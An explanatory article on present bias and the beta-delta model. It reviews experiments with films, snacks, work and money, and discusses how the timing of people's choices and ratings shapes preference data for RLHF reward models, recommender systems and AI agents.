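# Time-inconsistent preferences in data collected for AI training and personalization

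## What it means for a preference to depend on when the outcome arrives

People often rank the same two options differently depending on how far off the outcome is. Someone might plan on Sunday to spend Friday evening at the gym, then stay on the sofa when Friday evening comes. Economists have modelled this pattern since the 1950s, mostly to explain why people save less than they mean to or put off unpleasant work. It also affects AI systems, because developers train and personalize them on records of people's choices, some made at the last moment and others well in advance.

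Suppose someone opens a streaming service on a Monday evening, adds a documentary to the watchlist for the following Monday, and then watches an action film. The service now has two records of that person's preferences, made minutes apart. They don't yet contradict each other, since a person can want an action film tonight and a documentary next week. But if the person skips the documentary the following Monday and watches another action film, it becomes unclear which record a recommendation system should learn from.

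### Impatience and inconsistency

A person's preferences are time-inconsistent when they change between the same options as the outcome draws near, without the person having learned anything new. The term doesn't apply to someone who reads a bad review and drops a documentary they had planned to watch, because the review gave them new information.

Caring less about the future does not by itself make a person's preferences time-inconsistent. The founding paper on the subject, Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), separates two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. A man may look forward to champagne on September 26 because that is his birthday, in which case the weight stays the same as the date approaches. Or the weight may depend on how many days away the champagne is, in which case it changes a little every day. Only weights that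 depend on delay can make a person's later choices conflict with their plans, and they don't always do so. Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will go on endorsing it if and only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that each further period of delay reduces an outcome's value by the same proportion. Economists call this exponential discounting. Such a person gives 1958 the same weight relative to 1957 whether they are deciding in 1956 or in 1957, so they make the same decision in both years.

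That steady kind of impatience never reverses a person's ranking of outcomes as time passes, but real people's rankings do reverse. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). If people are asked on February 1 to choose between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15, nearly all choose the seven. If they are asked again on the morning of April 1, most are inclined to put the work off, even though that means an extra hour.

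Steady discounting also does a poor job of explaining how much people favour today over tomorrow. *Present Bias*, a later review by O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), considers a man who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted at that rate every day, he would value a day one year away at 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026, of today, so he would care roughly forty times more about now than about next year. Nobody discounts next year that steeply, so people who noticeably favour today over tomorrow must be treating today as special.

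### The beta-delta model

Present bias is the extra weight people give to whatever they feel immediately, compared with everything later. The usual way to write it down is the beta-delta model:

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

Here $u_t$ is the enjoyment, or utility, that a person feels in period $t$, and $u_{t+1}$ is the enjoyment in the next period. A period can be a day, a week or whatever length suits the problem. $U_t$ is the total value that the person places on the whole sequence at time $t$. Delta ($\delta$) is the ordinary discount factor, which is usually a little below 1 and is applied once for each period of delay. Beta ($\beta$) is applied once to every future period, however distant. A beta below 1 represents present bias, while a beta of 1 leaves only exponential discounting.

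In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson plots the discount curve for a beta of 0.6 and a delta of 0.99. The weights on successive periods are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582, so they drop sharply after the present period and then decline only slightly.

Before the formula was used for self-control, Phelps and Pollak (1968) introduced it in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* to describe how much one generation cares about its descendants. If the first factor is 1, a generation favours itself over later ones no more than ordinary discounting implies. Phelps and Pollak called this case perfect altruism, as *Perfect and total altruism* (2008) recounts. Laibson applied the same formula to a single person, with successive selves in place of generations, and called it quasi-hyperbolic. The name refers to the hyperbola, $1/(1+kx)$ for a delay of $x$, that psychologists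 had fitted to the choices of animals and later of people. O'Donoghue and Rabin coined the phrase "present-biased preferences" to name the human tendency rather than the shape of a curve.

The choice between the two curves affects how far in advance people should be asked about their preferences. Under a hyperbola, the weight people give an outcome grows gradually as it approaches, whereas under beta-delta it jumps at the last step, so a choice made one period ahead is as free of present bias as one made a year ahead. In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin tentatively favor the jump because nearly all of the effect concerns the immediate present, but they concede that little evidence compares the two forms directly. Beta-delta also doesn't specify how long "now" lasts, so anyone who wants to ask about preferences "in advance" has to determine that from data.

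The same review warns that discounting depends on when people feel something, not on when they pay or click. For example, a subscriber who pays tonight for a film to watch next Monday has chosen in advance, even though the payment record shows tonight's date.

### The two films in numbers

Suppose the action film gives 6 units of enjoyment on the night and nothing afterwards. The documentary gives 2 on the night and 6 later, perhaps because it comes up in conversation and proves useful at work. Suppose also that delta is 1 and beta is 0.5, the values Laibson (2018) used in a lecture "to build intuition".

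| | Enjoyment on the night | Enjoyment later | Value when choosing tonight | Value when choosing a week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action film | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| Documentary | 2 | 6 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 | 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 4 |

The action film wins 6 to 5 tonight, but the documentary wins 4 to 3 when the viewing is a week away. The person's taste in films and knowledge are the same in both columns. The ranking changes because beta shrinks only the documentary's later benefits tonight, while a week ahead it shrinks everything on both sides and so cancels out of the comparison.

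The preference reverses at any positive beta below 2/3, not just at one half. A week ahead, the action film is worth $6\beta$ and the documentary $8\beta$, so the person prefers the documentary at any positive beta. Tonight, the action film is worth 6 and the documentary $2 + 6\beta$, so the person prefers the action film if $6\beta$ is less than 4, which means beta is below 2/3. Above 2/3, the person picks the documentary on both occasions.

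Someone who has no present bias but is very impatient can make the same choice tonight. For this person, beta is 1 and delta is 0.5 per week. The documentary's later benefits arrive a week after viewing. Tonight this person values the action film at 6 and the documentary at 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, the same figures as before. A week ahead, the values are 3 for the action film and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for the documentary, so the action film wins again. The two people make opposite choices a week ahead, but they can't be distinguished by any number of last-minute choices between these two films.

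Present bias is also only one cause of time inconsistency. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) ran experiments that distinguish people whose choices change as time passes from people who, on a single day, rank a near pair of rewards differently from a distant pair. The two groups overlap less than the textbook account implies. About half of the subjects with time-inconsistent choices ranked near and distant pairs alike, and a quarter of the consistent subjects did not. At least half of all subjects were time consistent, so people like the one with the two films are common but far from universal. Experimental estimates of the average strength of present bias vary with what people are choosing.

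### Foresight, and "want" against "should"

People with the same beta can differ in whether they foresee their own change of mind. Naive people don't, while sophisticated people do and plan for it. Strotz described two ways to plan. A person can shut off the tempting option beforehand, or rule out plans they won't keep and choose the best of the rest. He used the first himself, taking his academic salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used.

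Foresight can lead to a worse choice. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins describes a choice between an OK film today worth 6, a good one next week worth 10 and a great one in two weeks worth 16, again with a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1. The naive viewer values them today at 6, 5 and 8, and decides to wait for the great film. A week later the good film is worth 10 and the great one still 8, so the viewer watches the good one. The sophisticated viewer foresees this switch, rules out the great film, compares 6 with 5 and watches the OK film today, which is the worst of the three. With costs, foresight helps. Offered a library fine of $10 now, $15 next week or $25 the week after, Collins's naive borrower keeps postponing and pays $25, while the sophisticated one pays $10 at once.

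A watchlist therefore means different things for different people. When a naive person adds a documentary, they sincerely want to watch it later, but the entry is a poor predictor of whether they will. A sophisticated person may leave the documentary off the list because they expect not to watch it, and a service would be wrong to infer that they dislike it.

Psychologists describe such pairs as a conflict between what people want to do and what they think they should do, a distinction drawn in *Negotiating with yourself and losing* (Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni, 1998). *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) builds on this distinction with a definition that closely fits the beta-delta model. Of two options, the "want" option gives more enjoyment at once, and the "should" option gives more in total over all later periods, with only ordinary discounting.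 In the paper's example, *Jurassic Park* is the "want" film and *Schindler's List* the "should" film, but because the labels are relative, either film might switch if paired with something else.

Milkman and colleagues point out that a "want" option's immediate benefits can be large enough to make it the better choice overall, so calling an option "should" does not mean that a person ought to choose it. If the documentary's later benefits fell from 6 to 3, it would still be the "should" film, but its total would be 5 against the action film's 6, and the viewer would prefer the action film both tonight (6 to 3.5) and a week ahead (3 to 2.5). A click on an action film therefore doesn't show whether the person abandoned a better plan or made the same choice they would have made in advance.

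### Two clocks

Writers on this subject often describe "horizons" as short or long, but the word covers two different intervals. Lead time is the time between a person's choice of an outcome and the start of that outcome. It is zero when the outcome starts immediately and positive when it starts later. Rating delay is the time between an experience and the person's judgment of it.

| Record | Lead time | Rating delay |
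|---|---|---|
| Pressing play | Zero | No rating |
| Adding a film to the watchlist for next Monday | One week | No rating |
| Thumbs-up as the credits roll | No choice | Near zero |
| Survey answer about a film seen last month | No choice | One month |
| Rater picks the better of two chatbot answers on screen | Zero | Seconds |
| Instruction to an AI agent to book a class for Friday | Days | No rating |

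The beta-delta model describes how lead time affects the weight someone gives to future outcomes, not how they will judge those outcomes afterwards. Ratings can also change with delay because the rater has learned more. A viewer who rates the documentary as the credits roll has received 2 units from it and can only guess at the other 6. A month later, some of those 6 have arrived, so a higher score reflects new information, which by definition is not time inconsistency. Lengthening either the lead time or the rating delay may move the records towards the documentary, but a longer lead time does so by removing temptation, while a longer rating delay does so by adding information.

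### How the records reach a system

Chatbot developers work largely with preference labels, recorded judgements that one output is better than another, or scores for one output. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common sources: paid raters who compare two answers side by side, and ordinary users who press a thumbs-up or pick between two drafts. On these labels the developer trains a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training pushes the number up for the chosen answer and down for the rejected one, so that the gap between them predicts how often people would prefer the first:

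$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts an even split, and if it scores A 2 points higher, it predicts that 88 percent of people prefer A. The developer then lets the chatbot generate answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the chatbot towards high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it can pass any leaning in the labels on to the chatbot. The standard reward model has no input for when a person made the judgement, so it treats a snap choice the same as a choice made a week ahead.

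Personalization relies mostly on logs, which services collect without asking users anything. A service records engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, viewing time, session length and return visits. From a user's past records it estimates how likely that user is to click on or finish each available item, and it puts the most likely ones at the top of the screen. It then logs the user's response to what is shown and uses it in the next round of training. Most of these records have a lead time of zero, because people press play when they want to watch. If the service in the example learned only from plays, it would put action films at the top of the screen on the evening the user had planned to watch the documentary, and another click on an action film would strengthen the estimate. Lambert mentions the same kind of evidence for chatbots, such as how long a page stays open or whether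 a user repeats a question, and cautions that developers use it without examining how the measurements interact with the product they come from.

### One horizon or several

Normalizing to one horizon means selecting, collecting or converting records so that all reflect the same lead time and rating delay. The streaming service could train on watchlist entries and ignore plays. It could collect new data by asking every user on Monday what they want to watch the following Monday. Or it could try to estimate from tonight's plays what the same people would have picked a week ahead. Converting the plays this way requires more than a value for beta, because some people who choose the action film tonight would also have chosen it in advance, as the example of the documentary with 3 later units shows.

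The question arises for datasets of preference labels because the standard method assumes that the timing of a judgement is harmless. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) states the underlying assumption that people label rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) objects that feedback given during an interaction rewards whatever earns immediate approval, and can mislead when the consequences of an answer come later. That objection is mainly about rating delay. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) comes closer to addressing lead time. It lists hyperbolic discounting among the biases that labels can carry, and proposes weighting each label by how rational the rater was likely to have been. The proposal assumes that bias hides a true preference. It also treats the bias as something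 like noise, but the person in the two-film example picks the action film every time. Giving that choice a smaller positive weight reduces its effect on the reward model but doesn't reverse it.

A service's logs usually contain both kinds of record already, with many more plays than watchlist entries, so the service has to decide how much each kind should count. Leaving the mixture alone is also a decision, and it favours whichever kind people produce more of.

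For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, the conflict can come up during a task, with no training involved. On Monday a person tells an agent to put on the documentary at eight o'clock the following Monday. When that time comes, the person asks for the action film. The agent has two instructions from the same person about the same evening, one with a lead time of a week and one with none, and it can carry out only one.

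## How large the shift between immediate and deferred choices is

Some people who plan to watch a documentary switch to an action film when the evening arrives, but how many people switch depends on what they are choosing. In experiments with films and snacks, the share of people who pick the more tempting option is 29 to 44 percentage points higher when they will get it right away than when they will get it about a week later. The comparable difference is about 2 points in a large set of DVD rental records, and there is hardly any difference in carefully run experiments with money.

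Some researchers report how many people switch, while others estimate beta, the factor by which people discount everything that isn't immediate. The number of people who switch depends on both beta and how closely matched the options are. With the two films described earlier, everyone with a beta below 2/3 switches. If the documentary's later benefits were worth 12 units instead of 6, only people with a beta below 1/3 would switch. The same group of people could therefore look more consistent with one pair of films than with another.

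### Films in the laboratory

The experiment closest to the streaming example is in *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999). People chose real films, either several at once for different days or one at a time. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) gives the main figures. The menu held 24 videos, some "lowbrow", such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and some "highbrow", such as *Schindler's List*. A lowbrow film was chosen by 66 percent of people for the same night, 37 percent for the following Wednesday, and 29 percent for the Wednesday after that.

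The first week of delay lowers the lowbrow share by 29 points, and the second lowers it by only 8 more. Hyperbolic and beta-delta curves both fall fastest at the start, so three points in time aren't enough to tell which is right. The figures suggest that data collectors can capture most of the shift by asking people one week ahead instead of two.

Present bias may not account for the whole shift. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman also predicted, and found, that people choose a more varied set when they pick several items together. Someone who has just chosen a comedy for tonight may add *Schindler's List* for Wednesday partly for variety. A service that asks users to plan a week of viewing in one sitting should therefore expect a list that is more varied, as well as more highbrow, than what they play night by night, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to temptation.

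### DVDs in people's homes

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same shift among paying customers. They obtained records of 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers, from March through June 2006. These customers paid a flat monthly fee, kept up to three discs at a time and owed no late fees. Each kept a ranked queue of films, and when a disc came back, the company sent the highest-ranked film available.

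Quickflix customers chose films in advance when they ranked them in the queue, then chose with no lead time when they decided which of the discs at home to watch that night. Quickflix recorded when discs went out and came back, but not when customers watched them, so Milkman and colleagues used the order of return to estimate the order of viewing.

To measure whether films were "should" films or "want" films, the researchers paid 145 American volunteers to rate 60 films each, drawn at random from a list of 1,040, on separate "want" and "should" scales. A film's score was the difference between its two ratings. Quickflix stocked 500 of the rated films, which had about nine raters each. They used these 500 to fit a formula that predicted a film's score from its genre, age, classification and other catalogue details, then applied it to all 17,258 films in the database. The most extreme "should"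 film was *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, and the most extreme "want" film was *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film.

The formula explained 44 percent of the variation in the average ratings. It describes what a type of film is like for most people, but a history enthusiast might well watch *Kokoda Frontline* for fun.

Customers kept "should" films longer, but not by much. The same customer kept a film 2 percent longer if it was one standard deviation further towards "should". *Kokoda Frontline* and *Alien vs. Predator* are near opposites, yet the model predicts that a customer will keep the first only 17 percent longer, or about a day and a half.

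The more direct test is whether customers returned films in a different order from the one in which they ranked them. Milkman and colleagues found 11,964 cases in which a customer had ranked one film above another, received them one after the other, and could have had both at home together. In 1,478 cases, or 12 percent, the customer returned the lower-ranked film first. The rate was 13.3 percent when the higher-ranked film was the more "should" of the two, and 11.3 percent when it was the more "want". After adjusting for running time and differences between customers, the gap was 1.3 percentage points. The abstract reports this as "1.3%", which is easy to misread as a relative change, but the relative change is about a tenth of the baseline rate. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

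Treating the whole 12 percent as present bias would overstate the effect, because customers returned discs out of order 11.3 percent of the time even when the film they put off was the lighter one, presumably because of moods, guests, running times and everything else that affects an evening. Only the excess over that rate is evidence of temptation. Counting every abandoned watchlist entry as a lapse of self-control would be the same mistake on a larger scale.

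This gap is much smaller than the one in the laboratory for several reasons. Customers had already chosen every film in the comparison, so those who never wanted documentaries contributed few of them. The scores are rough, which makes any real difference harder to detect. In some of the pairs, the customer must have watched the first film before the second arrived and so could not have reversed the order. Milkman and colleagues call their estimates conservative for this reason. When they ran the analysis separately for each customer, the effects were two and a half to seven times as large, though this analysis covered mostly heavier renters. About 55 percent of those customers leaned in the predicted direction, but about 50 percent would have done so by chance, so the 55 percent figure is not the share of customers who are present-biased.

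Smaller shifts take more data to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study would need about 43 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 66 to 37 percent at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting the difference between 13.3 and 11.3 percent under the same conditions would take about 4,200 pairs of rentals in each group. A company could therefore run the film experiment in an afternoon, but would need a large log to find the same tendency in observed behaviour.

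Customers might also sensibly keep a documentary because they are rarely in the mood for one and want it on hand when they are. Milkman and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the gap in holding time shrank as customers rented more. They argue that customers would have no reason to keep "should" films less over time if keeping them were the best policy. A customer one standard deviation above the average in rentals had a gap about 38 percent smaller than the average customer's. The tendency to reverse the order also seemed to weaken, but that result was not statistically significant.

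The researchers read this as people learning to manage their present bias. People could also be getting better at predicting how often they will be in the mood for a documentary, without gaining any self-control. Milkman and colleagues also asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had ever returned a "want" film before a "should" film they had rented earlier. About 65 percent said the "want" film was more appealing at the time, and 31 percent said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood. The survey supports present bias as the main cause, but for a sizeable minority, keeping a documentary longer was not a sign of conflict.

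### Snacks and juice

The largest shift in these experiments was in food choices. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen offered 200 employees of banks, insurers, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, either fruit (apples or bananas) or something less healthy (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts). Each person chose a snack to receive a week later. When the researchers returned that day, they let the person choose again.

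According to Laibson's figures, 74 percent of people chose fruit for the following week, but 70 percent chose chocolate for the same day. If everyone who didn't choose fruit in advance chose chocolate, chocolate's share rose from 26 to 70 percent, a shift of 44 points.

Read and van Leeuwen also varied hunger, by visiting people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Four groups of 50 covered every combination of hungry or full at the first and second visits. Two of the groups were in the same state both times, so their choices show the effect of delay without a change in appetite. People who were hungry when they chose for the following week picked unhealthy snacks more often than people who had just eaten. A choice made a week ahead can therefore still reflect how someone feels when making it, and the same may be true of a watchlist that a tired person fills in late at night.

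The shift was also larger among women than men. Read and van Leeuwen had expected this because earlier research had found that more women saw sweet foods as pleasurable but unhealthy. The size of the shift seems to depend on whether a person sees a conflict between the options, so an average from one group of users may not apply to another.

Read himself later questioned how much such findings prove. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) point out that the snack study shows that people change their minds, but not why. Present bias explains the change only if chocolate gives more pleasure at once and fruit gives more benefit later. They call that difference "an assumption and not an observation". They imagine a man who always books a Thai restaurant and always ends up at a Greek one. Nobody would call this present bias without evidence that Greek food gives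 its pleasure sooner.

The objection is weaker for snacks than for restaurants, since a separate panel in Amsterdam had ranked the fruit as healthiest. It is a real difficulty for a streaming service, because a log of people planning to watch documentaries but watching action films doesn't show what they get from either. That is why Milkman and colleagues had to pay people to rate the films.

People may also change their minds because they learn something. Read and colleagues describe a study of women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia and then asked for it once labour became painful. Nearly all the women who changed their minds were having their first child and had found out how much labour hurt, while those who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans. Researchers have often cited the study as a case of present bias, but changing a choice after learning something isn't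 time inconsistency by the definition used here. Including such cases would make the estimated effect too large.

In an experiment Laibson reports, 60 percent of thirsty people preferred a drink of juice immediately to twice as much five minutes later. When both options were 20 minutes further off, only 30 percent preferred the smaller drink. Thirst is unusually urgent, so 20 minutes may not be enough to shift film choices, but the result suggests that a choice made earlier the same evening may already differ from one made just before watching.

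### Work

Researchers can't estimate beta from switching rates. They need people to make many graded trade-offs, and the best-known example uses dull work. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks. The two jobs were copying rows of blurry Greek letters by clicking an on-screen keyboard and completing four rows of Tetris. Each task took just under a minute.

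In Week 1, participants used sliders to divide tasks between Week 2 and Week 3. In Week 2 they divided the same tasks again, with the earlier work now due that day. They did this at five exchange rates, with each task done in Week 2 removing between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks from Week 3. The researchers then drew one of these decisions at random, and the participant had to carry it out. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in Week 7, so the choices affected when people worked but not what they earned. Each week, before making any decisions, participants did ten tasks of each kind so that they knew what the work was like.

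The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to Week 2 when they decided a week ahead. When Week 2 came, they chose 24.1, about 9 percent fewer.

To turn this into a beta, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that tasks become more tiresome the more of them a person does in a day. When a participant decides in Week 2, the total burden is

$$(e_2 + 10)^{\gamma} + \beta\,\delta^{7}(e_3 + 10)^{\gamma}$$

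where $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the tasks in each week, 10 stands for the compulsory tasks, and $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor per day. The exponent $\gamma$ (gamma) measures how quickly the work becomes tiresome. A week earlier, beta applies to both terms and cancels out. The researchers estimated a gamma of 1.59, a delta of almost exactly 1 and a beta of 0.89.

A participant dividing 50 tasks between Weeks 2 and 3 at an even exchange rate would choose 25 and 25 in Week 1. In Week 2, a beta of 0.89 makes work in Week 3 look 11 percent less burdensome, and with these estimates the participant would do 21.5 tasks immediately and leave 28.5 for Week 3. With a gamma of 2, which means long sessions become tiresome faster, the same beta would shift only about 2 tasks to Week 3. With a gamma of 1.3, it would shift almost 7. Beta alone therefore doesn't predict how far behaviour will shift,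 even for people doing identical tasks.

People might also put off work because they misjudge how busy they will be. In Week 1, both later weeks may look free. By Week 2, the participant can see that the day is full, while Week 3 still looks empty, so they move work into Week 3. Someone with a beta of exactly 1 could do this, and the researcher would estimate a beta below 1. Making this mistake every week is a bias in predicting free time rather than a time-inconsistent preference. To the extent that this happens, the true beta for effort is closer to 1 than 0.89 is. Watchlists have the same problem, since a three-hour documentary is easy to schedule for a Monday that looks empty.

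Augenblick and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Participants made their Week 2 and Week 5 choices an average of about eight hours before the midnight deadline, and only 2 of the 80 ever had less than an hour left. This rules out a last-minute rush, but participants may still have been tired from the day.

The study's better evidence comes from offering participants a way to bind themselves to their plans. It repeated the three-week cycle in Weeks 4 to 6 and, in Week 4, let participants choose whether that week's plan or the next week's revision would be nine times as likely as the other to count. When neither option cost anything, 59 percent chose to favour the plan. They had moved 3.6 tasks out of Week 2 in the first cycle, while those who chose flexibility had moved only 0.9. People who merely misjudge their free time have no particular reason to want binding, because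 they expect to keep to their plans, and people who know that their plans are uncertain have a reason to avoid it.

Few people would pay to be bound. When binding cost 25 cents, 91 percent preferred flexibility, and when flexibility cost 25 cents, 90 percent chose to be bound. Choices made when both options were free show which one people lean toward, but reveal little about how much they care. Take-up also varies in the field trials Laibson lists, where 11 percent of smokers accepted an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test, and 28 percent of clients at a Philippine bank accepted a savings product that committed them to saving.

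The shift in work also shrank with repetition. Participants moved an average of 1.6 tasks across both cycles, which implies only about 0.7 in the second. The offer of commitment may have influenced that result, but like the DVD records, it suggests that estimates from newcomers may be too high for experienced users.

### Money

The same participants divided $20 between two dates at various interest rates, and received any immediate payment in cash before leaving the laboratory. Their beta for money was 0.97 using all the choices and 0.99 using only those with a three-week wait. The 0.99 estimate is indistinguishable from no present bias. The published version, *Working over Time* (2015), reports the same contrast between money and effort.

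Older experiments appeared to show a much larger shift. Read and colleagues describe one in which people answered two questions at a single sitting. 82 percent chose a smaller sum immediately over a larger one four weeks later, but only 37 percent chose the smaller sum when it was 26 weeks away and the larger one 30. This experiment didn't test whether people changed their choices as time passed. Halevy's experiments showed that the people who answer near and distant questions differently are often not the people who change their choices over time.

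People may also give such answers because money in hand is safe, while a promised payment may not arrive. Augenblick and colleagues describe experiments that varied this risk. When the earlier payment was certain and the later one had an 80 percent chance of arriving, people favoured the earlier one. When the chances fell to 50 percent for the earlier payment and 40 percent for the later one, people became more patient, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely to arrive as the earlier one. They put extra value on certainty, and a researcher who ignored the risk would have recorded this as present bias. Experiments that make late payments as reliable and convenient as early ones find almost no present bias on average. Similarly, a viewer who suspects that a film will leave the catalogue before Monday has a good reason to watch it tonight.

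Difficult arithmetic can lower the estimated beta as well. Laibson cites a survey in which people said they would want $20 in a month, or $100 in ten years, instead of $15 today. The first answer implies an annual discount rate of 345 percent and the second a rate of 19 percent. Extreme short-run impatience would produce this pattern, but so would adding an amount that feels reasonable and adjusting it too little for the length of the wait because the question is hard. A curve fitted to answers produced this way would show present bias even in people who give the present no special weight. Augenblick and colleagues' three-week comparison is less exposed to this problem, because the length of the wait is the same in both choices and only the lead time changes.

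Read and colleagues ran the more demanding test of having the same people choose twice. They recruited participants through a London School of Economics web page and offered them a smaller, earlier sum or a larger, later one, paid mostly in Amazon gift certificates. Participants chose several weeks before the earlier sum was due and again just before it. Some changed their minds, but as many became more patient as became less patient. In an earlier study of this kind, patients in a substance abuse programme mostly moved towards the immediate payment, while in another, business students mostly moved towards the larger, later one. Read and colleagues suspect that people in each group had talked to one another and shifted towards the choice their peers favoured.

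These results are a good reason not to apply betas estimated from money to films, food or chatbot answers. They are weaker evidence against present bias itself, because people get little enjoyment from a gift certificate until they spend it. The direction of change also matters, because counting only how many participants changed their minds would have made them look time-inconsistent, even though their choices did not shift on average.

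### Why a borrowed beta can mislead

The estimates below all use the beta-delta model. Most come from Augenblick and colleagues' participants. Laibson reports the last one, which comes from fitting a model of lifetime saving to household data on retirement wealth and credit card debt.

| What the choices concerned | Beta | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Copying Greek letters | 0.900 | 0.037 |
| Playing Tetris | 0.877 | 0.036 |
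| Both jobs, people who later chose to be bound | 0.835 | 0.055 |
| Both jobs, people who later chose flexibility | 0.965 | 0.022 |
| Cash, all waits | 0.974 | 0.009 |
| Cash, three-week waits only | 0.988 | 0.009 |
| Household saving and borrowing | 0.70 | 0.11 |

People in this experiment differed more from one another than the average for work differed from the average for cash. When Augenblick and colleagues estimated a beta for each person, 56 percent were present-biased about work, but 29 percent showed the opposite bias and took on more work once it was due immediately. A person's beta for work was almost uncorrelated with their beta for money (−0.05), so the researchers could not have predicted one kind of choice from the other.

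If the streaming service applied any of these averages to the two films in the earlier example, it would predict that nobody switches, because every figure in the table is above 2/3. But the individual betas for work averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If they followed a bell curve, about 11 percent of people would fall below 2/3, and those people would plan to watch the documentary and then watch the action film. Some of that spread is estimation error, so the real share could be smaller. It could also be larger, since the study measured these betas for copying Greek letters and playing Tetris, not for choosing films. To find out, the service would have to offer its own users the same films at both lead times and count how many switch in each direction.

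## Finding which horizon a record carries and why judgements shift

Before a service offers people the same choice at two lead times, it should audit its existing records. It should first work out when each kind of record was made relative to the outcome, then find out why judgements made at different times differ. Many apparent changes of mind turn out to be answers from different people or answers to different questions.

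### What each kind of record measures

| Record | Lead time | Rating delay | Who lives with the outcome | Who does the work of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater compares two answers | Zero, for an imagined user | Seconds to minutes | Other people | The rater, at once, for pay |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a product | No choice | Seconds | The user | The user, with one tap |
| User picks one of two drafts | Zero | Seconds | The user | The user, in the middle of another task |
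| Clicks and viewing time | Zero | No rating | The user | Nobody |
| Watchlist entry | Hours to months | No rating | The same person later, and anyone watching with them | The user, briefly |
| Satisfaction survey | No choice | Days to weeks | The user | The user, for several minutes |
| Standing instruction to an agent | Different each time it applies | No rating | The user, and anyone the agent deals with | The user, once, in advance |

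Standing instructions are the hardest records to assign a horizon to. If someone tells an agent on Monday morning to hide the news until noon every day, the lead time is zero that morning, but it grows each day and reaches three months by summer. A watchlist entry has no definite lead time until the person watches the film, and people never watch many of the films they list.

Datasets often lack the details needed to fill in such a table. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and usually don't record what the rater had already seen or how long they had been working. A timestamp shows when someone made a judgement, but an auditor also needs to know when the outcome began or the experience ended.

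### Raters who judge for someone else

Paid raters judge on behalf of other people. A rater who compares two answers about remortgaging a house is not taking out the loan, and never learns what happened to the person who asked. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that companies usually give these workers detailed instructions about which styles and values to favour. They leave open whether the workers follow the instructions or their own values, and whether judgements made at work carry over to users.

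*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) makes the common complaint that preference labels collected in a single session give too much weight to immediate feelings, so that training rewards agreement and validation. This is plausible when an upset user gives a comforting answer a thumbs-up, because the user feels the comfort. A paid rater isn't upset, so if raters also favour comforting answers, present bias would explain little of it. The likelier reasons are their instructions or their guesses about what users want.

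Raters do feel the effort of judging carefully right away. Suppose that checking a figure in an answer takes 2 units of effort now and adds 3 units to the expected value of a later quality bonus. A rater with a beta of 1 checks the figure. With a beta of 0.6, the added bonus is worth only 1.8 units today, so the rater skips the check and goes by how well the answers read. At the beta of about 0.9 that Augenblick and colleagues estimated for dull work, it is worth 2.7 units and the rater still checks. Average present bias would therefore change only close decisions. Without any bonus, however, a rater who cares only about effort and pay would never check, whatever their beta.

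Raters who label in haste favour answers whose faults are hard to spot. Paying them for the time they spend checking might fix this. Asking them to imagine the user's long-term interests would not, because the problem is hurried checking. It could easily be mistaken for short-sightedness about users' lives.

### Choosing the timing of an outcome for others

Even a careful rater may choose differently for a user than the user would. To test this, De Oliveira and Jacobson (2020), in *(Im)patience by Proxy*, recruited 220 people in pairs of friends and had each person divide tedious work between that day and a session six weeks later. The work was copying out passages of text, and the software rejected any copy with even one misplaced space. Each person made ten choices for themselves and ten for someone else, either their friend or a stranger. The choices differed in how many minutes of later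 work each minute of work today would replace, from half a minute to four. The experimenters then picked one of the twenty choices at random and put it into effect.

When a minute of work today replaced exactly one minute later, people assigned themselves about 39 of the 60 minutes that day. They preferred to get the work over with, which is the opposite of what present bias predicts. Those who knew nothing about the other person's patience assigned that person 2.1 fewer minutes today than they assigned themselves, averaged over all the exchange rates. The gap was 1.4 minutes for friends and 2.8 for strangers, but the experiment was too small to show that the gap depends on whether the other person is a friend.

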